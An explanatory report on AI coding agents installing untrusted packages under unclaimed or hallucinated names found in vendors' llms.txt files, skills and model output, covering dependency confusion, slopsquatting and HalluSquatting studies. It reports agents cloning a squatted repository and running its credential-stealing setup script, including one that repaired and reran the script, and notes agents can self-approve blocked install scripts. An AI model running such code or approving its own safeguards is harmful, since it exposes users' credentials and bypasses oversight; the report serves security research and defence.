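# Bruce Schneier's warning about AI coding agents installing untrusted code on corporate networks

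## How packages are installed and what coding agents are allowed to do

AI coding agents write software and can run commands on a computer. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier warned, in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), that they are "not yet trustworthy". Agents inside large companies had installed code that outside researchers had published under names nobody owned. The agents had found those names in software vendors' own documentation, and Schneier expects attackers to exploit the same weakness. Following a single install from start to finish makes it easier to see how this can happen, because an install does much more than copy files.

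### From the command to running code

Most of the code in a typical application comes in packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that a developer adds to a project. Most packages depend on other packages. Developers get them from public stores called registries, such as the npm registry for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package manager is the program that fetches a package from a registry and installs it. The usual one for Python is pip, and the usual one for JavaScript is npm, which has the same name as the registry.

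Suppose a developer types `npm install acme-charts` to install a charting library from an imaginary vendor, Acme. npm sends the name to the registry, which returns a list of the package's versions, with the address of a compressed archive and a checksum for each. Because the command doesn't specify a version, npm normally takes the one the publisher has tagged as the latest. It downloads the archive, compares it with the checksum and unpacks it into the project's folder. It then does the same for every package that `acme-charts` depends on, and for everything those packages depend on in turn, so a single command can install hundreds of packages. The checksum lets npm detect a damaged or altered download, but it doesn't show who put the archive in the registry.

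A package can also carry install scripts, which run automatically during installation. According to npm's documentation, `preinstall` runs first, then `install`, then `postinstall`. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code on a machine before it can use the package. GitHub, which owns npm, notes that several popular packages rely on install scripts.

An install script runs as an ordinary program, under the account of whoever gave the command. Unless someone has restricted its access, it can read anything the developer can, including source code, the private keys that open company servers, and the access tokens that cloud tools leave in the home directory. It can also open a network connection and send all of this elsewhere. It has usually finished before the developer writes any code that uses the new library. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*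 (2026) quotes GitHub's description of install scripts as the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

That description came with an announcement that the default would change. npm 12 appeared on 8 July 2026, according to Robert, a blogger who took the date from the registry's timestamps. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that, from that version on, npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. By default, it also refuses to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. In a planning note for the release, npm (2026) acknowledged that the rival tools pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno already blocked install scripts by default. pnpm had done so since January 2025.

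The new default is an improvement but leaves gaps, one of which is that many machines do not have it. npm usually comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the Node release of early October 2026 still included npm 11.20.0, according to JSer.info's *Node.js 26.11.0 (Current)* (2026). npm 12 appears in Gonzaga's *Node.js 27.0.0-alpha.0.0.0 (Alpha)* (2026), the notes to a test version dated 29 October. The npm team had hoped to bring it to Node 24 and 26 as well, but listed both steps as tentative. Late npm 11 versions only warn about the scripts that npm 12 would block, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), so if a developer installed the October release of Node and did not upgrade npm, those scripts still ran, with a warning.

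Blocking install scripts stops only the code that would run during installation. The rest of the package still runs when the developer's program loads it, with the same rights and file access as an install script. The npx tool, which runs JavaScript commands, can download and run a stranger's code in a single step, because it can fetch a command's package from the npm registry if the command is not already on the machine. When a Python package comes as source code instead of a ready-built file, pip runs build instructions written by the package's publisher.

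### What a name proves

Anyone can open an account on a public registry and publish a package under any name that is still free. This openness is much of the reason the registries grew so large. Registries do not check whether the person who registers `acme-charts` has any connection to Acme. npm also offers names with a prefix, such as `@acme/charts`. Only the owner of a prefix can publish under it, but the prefix also goes to whoever registers it first.

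Now suppose that Acme never published `acme-charts`. Perhaps it renamed the library before release, or someone writing a tutorial misremembered the name. The documentation then contains an unclaimed name, one that it refers to but nobody has registered. Anyone who follows the instructions gets a harmless error message until a stranger registers the name. After that, the same command from Acme's own website installs whatever the stranger has uploaded. Domain names carry the same risk, since anyone can register one that a company has let lapse or never bought.

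A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. The best-known case, and the one Schneier had in mind, is SolarWinds. In 2020 it emerged that intruders had hidden a back door in updates to that company's network management software, and that thousands of customers had installed the updates as a matter of routine. Package registries have had many smaller cases. The npm team's planning note for npm 12 lists among them the March 2026 hijacking of axios, a popular JavaScript package, and the Shai-Hulud worm, which, by Robert's account, used stolen credentials to compromise dozens of packages. In cases like these the attacker has to break into an account or a build system, but registering an unclaimed name requires no break-in.

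### The agent at the keyboard

Everything so far would apply to a developer working alone in 2015. What has changed is who types the command.

A coding agent consists of a language model, which can only produce text, and a surrounding program that acts on that text. The program sends the model the task, some of the project's files and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, fetching a web page or running a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces its next request. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, which may take a few turns or hundreds.

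An agent asked to add a sales chart to a web page might fetch Acme's documentation, find `npm install acme-charts` in it, run that command, read that the install succeeded, and write the code that draws the chart. None of these steps requires the agent to check who published the package or when, though it could find both in the registry. Many human developers don't check either, but a person on an unfamiliar page will sometimes hesitate over a package that is two days old and has no other users. Once an agent sees that the install succeeded, its task gives it no reason to investigate the package.

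A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's account, so the agent and every program it launches can access the developer's files and credentials. If the agent starts npm and npm starts an install script, the script inherits the developer's permissions. The operating system also records which program started which, and a script can read this record, called the process chain, to learn whether an agent launched the install. On a company's build servers, the account belongs to no particular person but often holds the credentials for publishing the company's own software, which may be even more useful to an attacker.

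Permissions determine which of a model's requests can run on the computer, and they vary considerably by product and setting. In the cautious arrangement, the agent shows the user any command that could change something and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Both of the best-known agents began that way. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, asked before it edited files or ran commands that might alter the system, though users could turn off these prompts with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool followed in April 2025 with a similar default and a "full auto" mode, which dropped the prompts but cut off network access and confined the agent's changes to the project folder. Both companies have since reworked these modes, but the choice remains between having a person review each step and using what is usually called a sandbox, which limits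 what the agent's commands can touch when nobody is watching.

Neither is well suited to catching an unclaimed name. An approval prompt displays the command but not who owns the package name, which is the fact that matters. A careful user who checks `npm install acme-charts` against the vendor's documentation will find that the two match. Many users also tire of the prompts and tell the agent to stop asking about commands that begin with `npm install`, which amounts to approving every package in the registry in advance.

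A sandbox without a network connection blocks the install, but it also blocks the installs the work depends on. Sooner or later somebody adds an exception for the registry, where an attacker can register the unclaimed name. The sandbox is still worth having because it can limit the damage. A malicious package running inside it may have no credentials to steal and no way to send them out.

npm 12's approval rule runs into a related difficulty. npm's documentation describes how it works: at the end of an install npm lists the packages whose scripts it skipped, and the user can approve them by name, in which case the approval covers only the version the user reviewed, or approve all of them with a single command. The rule assumes that someone does the reviewing. An agent with permission to run npm commands can run the approval command too, and if a library fails to work because its script did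 not run, approving everything is an obvious next thing to try. A company that counts on this safeguard would have to keep the approval out of the agent's hands.

### A file written for agents

Vendors now write some of their documentation primarily for agents. The usual form is llms.txt, a text file that a website publishes to guide AI systems through its content. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, proposed it on 3 September 2024 in */llms.txt* (2024) and revised it in August 2026. Web pages mix their information with menus, advertisements and scripts that are hard to remove cleanly, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a short, plain file with the essentials and a list of links saves time and money.

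Howard's *The /llms.txt file, v2* (2024), which carries the August revision, defines the format. The file uses Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and links in plain text. It must begin with a heading that names the project or site, which is the only required part. A short summary, any amount of free text without further headings, and sections of links can follow, in that order. Each link can have a note describing it. Howard's example is the file for FastHTML, a Python library. It starts with a sentence on what the library does, followed by a warning that the library is not compatible with the syntax of the similarly named FastAPI, and then links to a quick-start guide, reference pages and a sample application. Acme's file could also include a line on how to install `acme-charts`, either in the free text or in a page that it links to.

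Many sites add a longer companion file, llms-full.txt. Website Spec's */llms-full.txt* describes it as the full content of a site's key pages joined into one file, so that an agent can fetch the entire documentation at once. The file therefore includes any install commands on those pages. Howard's revised proposal sets no rules for llms-full.txt.

The 2026 revision of llms.txt mostly formalizes what people were already doing. According to *Changes* (2026), the summary that accompanies it, the original text did not cover how agents should use the file. Under the new version, they view or search llms.txt for what they need and then follow the relevant links. The revision also gives web pages a standard way to point to the llms.txt file that covers them, so agents no longer have to guess its address. If a site has several such files, the most specific one applies. These changes make the files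 easier to find and use, which also means that an error in one spreads further. Documentation platforms such as Mintlify and GitBook generate the file automatically, so a wrong package name in an old tutorial can reach agents without any employee rechecking it.

llms.txt has no official standing. Website Spec's */llms.txt* calls it a convention and "not a ratified standard", and warns against likening it to robots.txt, the much older file in which a site states which automated visitors it accepts. llms.txt grants and withholds nothing. Nor does it come with any means of verification. webhosting.today (2026) pointed out in June that the specification had no provisions for signing a file or checking its integrity, and that none of the 110 files it had found on hosting companies' sites carried a signature or checksum. The August revision adds none. This is a fair complaint, since whoever breaks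 into a website can rewrite its llms.txt unnoticed, but signatures would not help with unclaimed names. Acme really did write the line about `acme-charts`. A signature would confirm as much, and the package would still belong to someone else.

The problem of unclaimed names differs from prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI and Security*, a 2025 article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Schneier as saying of prompt injection that "we simply don't know how to defend against these attacks". Both weaknesses arise because an agent takes in information and instructions through the same channel, as text. But with an unclaimed name, nobody need have planted anything, as Alon Hertz, one of the researchers behind the study that Schneier cited, explained in an interview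 that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's post. The vendor may have written the instruction in good faith, and it becomes dangerous only later, when somebody else claims the name, so a filter that searches documentation for hostile text would find none.

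## 2021 to July 2026: package names that nobody owned

Large companies were installing strangers' code under unregistered package names before anyone sold coding agents. In the first big demonstration, the companies' own build systems installed the code.

### Dependency confusion

In 2020 the security researcher Alex Birsan studied a file listing the packages that one of PayPal's programs needed. Some were on the npm registry, and Birsan took the rest to be private packages that PayPal kept on an internal server. According to NetSec.News, he then scanned millions of domains belonging to large companies, extracted the names of JavaScript packages, and picked out those that nobody had registered on npm. Such names are rarely secret, because any visitor to a web page can read the code that runs in their browser, including the package names.

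Birsan then registered the names himself. Many companies had set up their package managers to search both a private registry and a public one, and to choose between packages of the same name by version number. Suppose Acme has a private Python package, `acme-billing`, at version 2.3, and an outsider publishes version 99.0 of a package with the same name on PyPI. With the option `--extra-index-url`, pip checks both registries and installs the higher version, as Willison (2021) pointed out, so Acme's next build fetches the outsider's package. Birsan called this dependency confusion. His packages did no damage. They carried a small script that reported back to him that it had run, according to Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021), and he tested only companies whose bug bounty rules or testing agreements allowed such attempts.

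MacRumors' *Researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021) reported that the script ran inside more than 35 major companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Netflix, Tesla and Uber. Most of them had over 1,000 employees. In The Stack's *Security researcher hacks Apple Google Microsoft*, Birsan says Shopify's build system installed his `shopify-cloud` package a few hours after he uploaded it and tried to run the code inside. He also says Apple paid him $30,000 after a package he had put on npm in August 2020 ran on several machines in its network. His rewards totaled about $130,000. Schneier (2021) shared the story in *Dependency Confusion* that February and called it a "clever attack", so he had known about this kind of weakness for more than five years when he wrote about coding agents.

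More than three quarters of the callbacks came from companies using npm packages, though that may only be because Birsan had found more npm package names. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* quotes him as saying that he could identify private Ruby package names at only eight organizations, four of which were vulnerable.

The build systems worked as configured, and in cases like Shopify's nobody looked at the package before it ran. Birsan did not have to trick anybody. No AI system was involved, so build systems were installing strangers' code unattended before coding agents existed. Birsan was limited to names that a company's engineers had already written into their own software.

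GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommended a fairly simple remedy, which was to give private packages names with a prefix. This works only if the company registers that prefix on the public registry before somebody else does. In May 2026, five years after Birsan's report, Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) described an attacker using the same method. The attacker had registered prefixes that matched companies' internal ones, such as `@payments-widget` and `@travel-autotests`. Install scripts in those packages downloaded a second program and passed it information about the developer's machine.

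### Names that language models made up

Birsan used the names of real private packages, but a language model can also produce names of packages that don't exist, which is usually called package hallucination. The model generates text by predicting likely continuations, and package names follow conventions, so it can easily produce a plausible name whether or not anyone has published a package under it. Registering a hallucinated name and waiting for people to install the package is called slopsquatting.

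In June 2023, security researcher Bar Lanyado reported that models often recommended packages that did not exist, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. For a follow-up at the company Lasso Security, he collected about 2,500 questions on five programming platforms and put them to several models. One recurring wrong answer was `pip install huggingface-cli`. Developers use the huggingface-cli tool to work with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it comes in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name and tracked its downloads.

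Accounts differ on how many times the package was downloaded. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, gives 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and adds that nobody knows how many came from AI-generated commands. The AI Incident Database names Alibaba among the companies that downloaded the package. Even the lower figure is large for an empty package, but it would also include downloads by people who guessed the name or copied it from someone else's instructions.

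Lanyado also found high hallucination rates. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI package hallucinations are creating a new supply chain risk* reports 24.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 64.5% for Google's Gemini. A much larger academic study soon found lower rates for the GPT models. It has become the standard reference, but its numbers need careful interpretation.

### What the 19.7% and the 43% count

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. Three were commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 were open-source. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For the other half, the researchers had a language model turn the descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing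 576,000 code samples in total.

The name a program uses to load a library often differs from the name of the package that contains it, so the code alone doesn't always show which packages it needs. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names in three ways. They looked for install commands in the output, which appeared only 7% of the time. They gave each code sample back to the model that had generated it and asked which packages the code required. They also gave the model the original task again and asked which packages the task would require. They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

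The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, were on neither list. The 19.7% is a share of all names, counting repeats, and most of the names came from direct questions about packages. It does not mean that a fifth of the code samples contained an invented name. Socket, a software security company, mistakenly treats the paper's rates as shares of outputs when it writes that the two worst models hallucinated "in over a third of outputs". The overall figure also depends on the choice of models. Because 13 of the 16 were open-source, it is close to their average of 21.7%. The commercial models averaged 5.2%, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. GPT-4's rate was 4.05%, less than a fifth of what Lanyado had measured.

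The count missed invented names that somebody had already registered before January 2024, because those names were on the list and passed as genuine. Spracklen and colleagues observe that the same problem undermines any defense that only checks whether a package exists, since an attacker begins by creating the package.

An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly. To test for this, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced invented names and ran each ten more times to see how often the same name reappeared. The test covered four models and only Python. The name returned in all ten repeats in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. Because the test used only prompts that had already produced an invented name, the 43% does not estimate how often developers would see one. Still, the result shows that many of these errors are stable enough for an attacker to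 collect them in advance by asking the same questions as everybody else.

Most of the invented names (81%) were each produced by only one model. When asked directly, three of the four models could tell invented names from real ones more than 75% of the time, which gave some hope that models might be able to check their own output.

### The same test on newer models

These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For the current version of the study, from November, Churilov checked each name twice against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions used invented names, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. Earlier versions reported higher rates, 4.62% to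 6.10% of mentions, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong when it loaded real libraries whose packages have different names.

By this measure, the models of 2026 did about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, since Churilov took names only from install commands and the lines that load libraries, and did not ask the models for a list. The wide gap between commercial and open models has disappeared, at least among leading ones. DeepSeek's model, whose weights anyone can download, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the others. Very small models still invent names at the old rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in August, and on average 24.7% of the Python package names they gave did not exist. One model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run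 on a laptop, invented nearly half of its 100,896 names across all the languages in the test.

All five models in Churilov's test had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four AI companies at once. A test of this size costs roughly $1,160 in model fees.

Yet few people seem to have tried. The list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which allowed a comparison with names that had stayed private. During that period, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 private invented names, about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to detect anything but a big increase after publication, but there was clearly no rush to register the names. At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware. At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously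 hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

The models in Churilov's study wrote code but could not look anything up or install anything. The study does not show whether an agent that can do both would make fewer of these mistakes or only act on them faster.

### An invented name in 237 repositories

In January 2026 an invented package name turned up in skills written for AI agents. A skill is a small set of plain-language instructions, kept in a file called SKILL.md, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

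In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, writes that he began looking for npx commands with unpublished package names in July 2025, after a vendor's documentation led him to one. When he extended the search to GitHub, the name `react-codeshift` kept coming up. Two real tools have similar names: `jscodeshift`, which rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and `react-codemod`, which does the same for programs built with the React library. A language model had apparently combined the two names.

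In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single change made on 17 October 2025 to a public collection of skills. Someone had added 47 AI-generated skills, apparently without reviewing them, and at least two included instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. Other people then copied the collection. About 100 repositories kept the file in its original location, one user put copies into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, none of them a major project.

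His package was empty. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because registry mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. The count usually drops to zero after that, but this package had another 12 downloads over the next five days, between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files. That is the most likely explanation, since the files were written for agents, but the download count doesn't show whether an agent ran the command or a person read the same file and typed it.

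The traffic was tiny, and the case is interesting mainly because of how the name spread. With Lanyado's package, the mistake had to happen again in each conversation, and a better model might have stopped making it. Here one model made the mistake once, and people copied the name into files that any agent could load, including agents whose models would never have produced it. npx requires confirmation before it fetches a package, but the prompt shows only the package's name and version, and an agent with the right permissions can confirm.

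### Predictable names

By mid-2026 skills had their own public registries, and two studies published that July measured how agents handle them. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested four models on their own and eight agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with 15,000 requests for a suitable skill. A third of the requests came from developer forums. The rest described real, published skills, so a right answer existed. All 12 setups named skills that the researchers could not find in the registries or on GitHub, at an average rate of 36.9% for the agents.

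That figure isn't comparable to Churilov's 5%, because Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct name once, however often it occurred. A system that recommended one real skill a thousand times and one invented skill once would score 50%. Claude Code's rate was 34.6%, but it declined to name any skill for 90.9% of the requests and produced 81 invented names in the whole test. A developer using it would rarely have seen one.

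The names did recur. In a test of ten repeats, much like Spracklen's, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned its most frequent invented name 7.8 times out of ten on average. Open models were far less consistent, at 1.5 to 2.0 times. When asked whether a given skill existed, seven models did no better than chance, so the earlier hope that models could check themselves did not extend to skills.

Web search helped little, although the researchers had told most of the setups to search before answering. Many invented names describe common things. A search for `text-editor-tool`, for example, returns many pages about text editors, but none of them shows that the skill doesn't exist. To test whether an agent would install a skill whose name it had invented, Yuan and colleagues put a harmless one on GitHub under a name that Claude Code kept inventing, `classification-model-builder`. They gave Claude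 Code the original request, and it recommended the skill as before. When they told it to install its recommendation, it searched GitHub, found their placeholder and installed it.

The other study, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), names the attack adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. An attacker picks something popular, repeatedly asks several models for it, notes which wrong names come up most often, and registers the best one still available. The attacker then puts a prompt injection under that name. The victim's own agent fetches it, so nobody has to send the victim anything.

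The study covers code repositories and skills, not packages, but the weakness is similar. A repository's address on GitHub has an owner and a name, as in `kavishdevar/librepods`, and people tend to remember only the name. If a developer tells an agent to "clone librepods" (download a copy of the project), the agent has to supply the owner.

Spira and colleagues first asked six models, without any tools, for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model and repository. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers about five famous projects from before 2019, and in 92.4% of answers about ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub. Almost any model would do badly on the recent projects, because most of them were newer than its training data. A wrong owner is useful to an attacker only if nobody has registered the account, and the models often named existing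 accounts unrelated to the project. The better measure of the danger is how often they named an owner that anyone could have registered, which was in 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects.

The wrong answers were easy to guess because the models often used the project's name as the owner's name. All six models produced `deeptutor/deeptutor`, for example. An attacker could register the matching account for each new project on GitHub's trending list without querying any model.

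When models had tools, the results depended heavily on whether they searched the web. In tests of Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, the agent got the address right 93.4% of the time when it searched first and wrong 99.1% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs, depending on the model and on seemingly trivial differences in wording. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it searched in 99% of runs when told to clone a project but in only 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched more often when asked to print the command. In a separate test with the plain instruction to clone, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on the recent projects.

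For the attack, the researchers registered `librepods/librepods`, the wrong address that models gave most often for that project. In its README file, they asked the reader to run a setup check. The check's script searched the disk for credential files, which the researchers had filled with fake credentials, and sent them out. The researchers told each of six coding assistants to clone librepods in 20 trials, and also gave some of them a harmless follow-up such as "how to run it".

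| Coding assistant | Model | Cloned the false repository (of 20) | Ran the script (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |

No assistant refused because of what the script contained. In one informal observation, an agent found a syntax error in the attack script, corrected it and reran the script until it worked. The samples were small and came from a single project, which was chosen because models got its owner wrong, and several of the models were already old by July. The results show that the attack works, but they are little guide to how often it would succeed against a typical user.

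The results for skills were even worse. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and installs skills from a public registry called ClawHub. When asked to install `skill-vetter`, a popular tool for checking other skills, it tried the unregistered name `vetter` in 38 of 40 trials across four models. Spira and colleagues blame ClawHub's own installation guide, which is genuine and contains nothing hostile. OpenClaw loads the guide with every such request, and the guide uses the word "skill" so often that the models seem to treat it as filler and drop it from the name. Across 14 skills that the researchers had picked for their awkward names, 127 of 140 attempts ended at a name that an attacker could have registered.

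### When the reader can also install

A developer who got `pip install huggingface-cli` from a chatbot in early 2024 had to copy it into a terminal. Many probably did so without checking it, but each had a chance to question it and made a separate decision to run it. An agent can produce a package name, install the package and run the code in one task. Unless its permissions require approval, the developer may first see the package's name in the finished program, or never see it.

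Failed installs are also less useful as a warning when an agent runs them. A person who gets an error for an unclaimed package name learns that the name was wrong and might tell somebody. An agent can try another name and finish the job without anyone noticing that a stranger could have claimed the first one.

Agents can also check more than most people do, and the Cursor CLI tests show how much that can help. But searching worked in those tests because a correct address existed and was easy to find. When there is no correct answer, as with many of the skill requests, a search can make a wrong answer look correct.

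Finally, attackers have many more names to exploit than Birsan did. The build systems he fooled would install a stranger's package unattended, but only under a name the company's engineers had put there. An agent may take a name from its model's output, a widely copied skill file, or a vendor's documentation. Many companies running the same model will tend to get the same wrong names, so an attacker can target all of them by registering one name.

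As of July 2026, nobody knew how often agents at real companies were installing packages this way. Lanyado and Eriksen had download counts, which do not identify the program that made each download, and the installations in the two July studies took place under test conditions. To find out, somebody would have to publish a package that reported which program had launched its installation.

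## August 2026: the scan of llms.txt files

In August 2026 Alon Hertz and colleagues at an Israeli startup reported that they had published packages of this kind. To find names that agents were likely to come across, they first searched the llms.txt and llms-full.txt files on large companies' websites. The search also let them count how often official documentation refers to a package or domain that anyone could register.

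### What the researchers counted

The news report that Schneier quotes calls Hertz's employer a "stealth startup", a company that has not yet launched publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies it as Pandex. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, gives the most detailed outline of the method. By that account, Hertz started with about 15,000 companies and collected llms.txt files from 6,214 live domains. The domains belonged to defense contractors, large technology firms and Fortune 500 companies.

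A scan like this isn't difficult, and an attacker could run one too. llms.txt usually sits at a standard address, so a program can request it from thousands of domains, extract the names in the install commands and look up each one in the right registry. According to 三村, Hertz counted packages, domains and subdomains that the files gave in installation or setup instructions and that an outsider could have obtained. An ordinary dead link would not count. The researchers registered only a handful, and registries reject some names that look free (npm rejects names too similar to an existing package's), so a few of the others might have been unavailable.

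The researchers found 8,265 files, more than the number of domains because many domains had both llms.txt and llms-full.txt. Of these files, 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to at least one unclaimed name. Each was on a different domain, so about 1.9% of the domains had such a file.

The meaning of the 1.9% depends on what the 6,214 domains are. They are probably the domains where the researchers found a file, out of the 15,000 companies they started with. In that case, 1.9% is the error rate among companies that publish these files, and the affected sites make up about 0.8% of all the companies. If the 6,214 are instead all the domains the researchers checked, at least two thirds of them must have had a file, assuming no site had more than the usual two. No other survey has found a share close to that. For instance, a census of 100 cybersecurity companies on the blog ai.rud.is found a real file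 at about a third of them.

Accounts of the scan disagree on the number of files. The passage Schneier quotes gives 8,265, as does TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, but Tom's Hardware and 三村 give 8,565. Nobody has explained the difference. 三村 gives the same 6,214 domains as the others, which makes a second, larger scan unlikely, and because the file counts differ by one digit, somebody may have mistyped. TechRadar credits its story to Ars Technica, and its wording is very similar to the passage in Schneier's post, so the lower figure may have only one source. The higher figure appears in the two accounts that draw most directly on the researchers' own description. The difference hardly affects the result, since 120 out of 8,565 is still 1.4%.

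The other mismatch may not be a conflict, because the sources count different things. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* that the 120 files contained 227 install commands. Tom's Hardware reports 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled or out of date, and 三村 reports more than 237 names that an outsider could have claimed, including domains and subdomains. Either total is roughly two per affected file. One command can install several packages, the same name can appear in several commands, and a reference to a lapsed domain need not be an install command.

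Like Spracklen's study of invented names, all these counts leave out names that a stranger had already taken. For example, the researchers found that somebody had already put malware under a name that agents could install by following the documentation of Clerk, a login service. A scan of the files alone would also miss commands on the pages that llms.txt links to. On the other hand, the counts don't show how prominent each name was. A wrong command in a popular product's quick-start guide can mislead people every day, but it counts the same as one in a tutorial for a discontinued product, which may never mislead anyone.

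### How a correct-looking document comes to name something nobody owns

Companies often write documentation before a release, and many of these errors probably begin when their plans then change. Tom's Hardware gives the made-up example of a writer who puts `pip install wtf-software` in the instructions, unaware that the company has decided to call the package `wtf-software-beans`. The shorter name stays in the documentation and remains available to register. Old tutorials can have the same problem if a company later renames or withdraws a package.

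TechRadar adds human error and copy-and-paste mistakes. Attackers have long registered common misspellings of popular packages to catch people who mistype a command, which is known as typosquatting. 三村 points out that when the official documentation contains the dangerous name, even people who copy the command exactly are caught.

A tool's name can also differ from the name of the package that contains it. If a writer puts the tool's name after `npx`, the command may work on the writer's machine because the right package is already installed there. On a machine without it, npx looks for a package with the tool's name, which may not exist. Testing the command at the company would not reveal the problem.

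The unclaimed packages were spread over six registries: PyPI, npm, RubyGems for Ruby, NuGet for Microsoft's .NET, crates.io for Rust and Packagist for PHP. So a defense in one package manager, such as npm 12's block on install scripts, addresses only part of the problem.

Some installation guides use a command such as `curl https://wtf-software.ok | sh`, another of Tom's Hardware's examples, which downloads a script from a website and runs it immediately. No registry or package manager is involved, so whoever controls the domain decides what runs on the reader's computer and can change it at any time. The researchers found expired domains ending in .dev and .io, both popular with software companies. Registrars normally send reminders before a domain expires, but the person who receives them may not know that an installation guide still depends on the domain.

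Acme may get no reminder if it used a free subdomain, because it never owned the address and has nothing to renew. Hosting services such as Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify give each project an address under their own domain, so Acme's setup script might be at `acme-setup.netlify.app`. When Acme deletes the project, the address can become available to the service's other customers, and an attacker may be able to take it over for free. The researchers found abandoned subdomains at all four services.

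Finally, a language model may have written the documentation. TechRadar lists hallucinated documentation among the possible causes. In June 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a related risk for domains called phantom squatting, which means registering web addresses that language models tend to invent. It lists automatically generated documentation as one place where such addresses can end up. Publishing a model's passing mistake in documentation would make it permanent, as happened with `react-codeshift`. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 120 files by cause, so the number due to AI-written text is unknown.

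Better models might solve package hallucination, but they would not solve this problem. A model that never invents a package name will still install the unclaimed package if it follows the vendor's instructions exactly. Searching doesn't necessarily help either, because an agent that looks up Acme's installation instructions will find the ones that contain the mistake.

### Whether anyone reads the files

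Most llms.txt files seem to go unread, and an error in an unread file does no harm. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026), a study for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, covered all 137,210 domains that used the company's web analytics and had visitors in May 2026. About 38,000 of them published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests that month, from people or machines. The remaining 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests in total. Search marketing tools and general web crawlers made many of these, and the bots that fetch pages for AI search engines made only 1.1%.

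In May 2026, Google told website owners that they did not need an llms.txt file to appear in its AI search results. A few days later, the Chrome team added a check for the file to its Lighthouse testing tool, and people asked John Mueller of Google about the contradiction. He replied that the file was "not done for search" and called it a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read developer documentation.

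The traffic data supports Mueller on that exception, which is the use that matters here. AI agents and the services that support them made 2,302 of the requests, more than any other kind of AI bot, and Claude Code fetched the files more often than any AI search engine or chatbot did. AI bots made no requests for llms.txt files that didn't exist. Linehan concludes that they fetch a file when a link, an index or a user directs them to it, rather than checking every site for one. An agent working with Acme's software has a reason to open Acme's documentation and may well find a link to the llms.txt file there.

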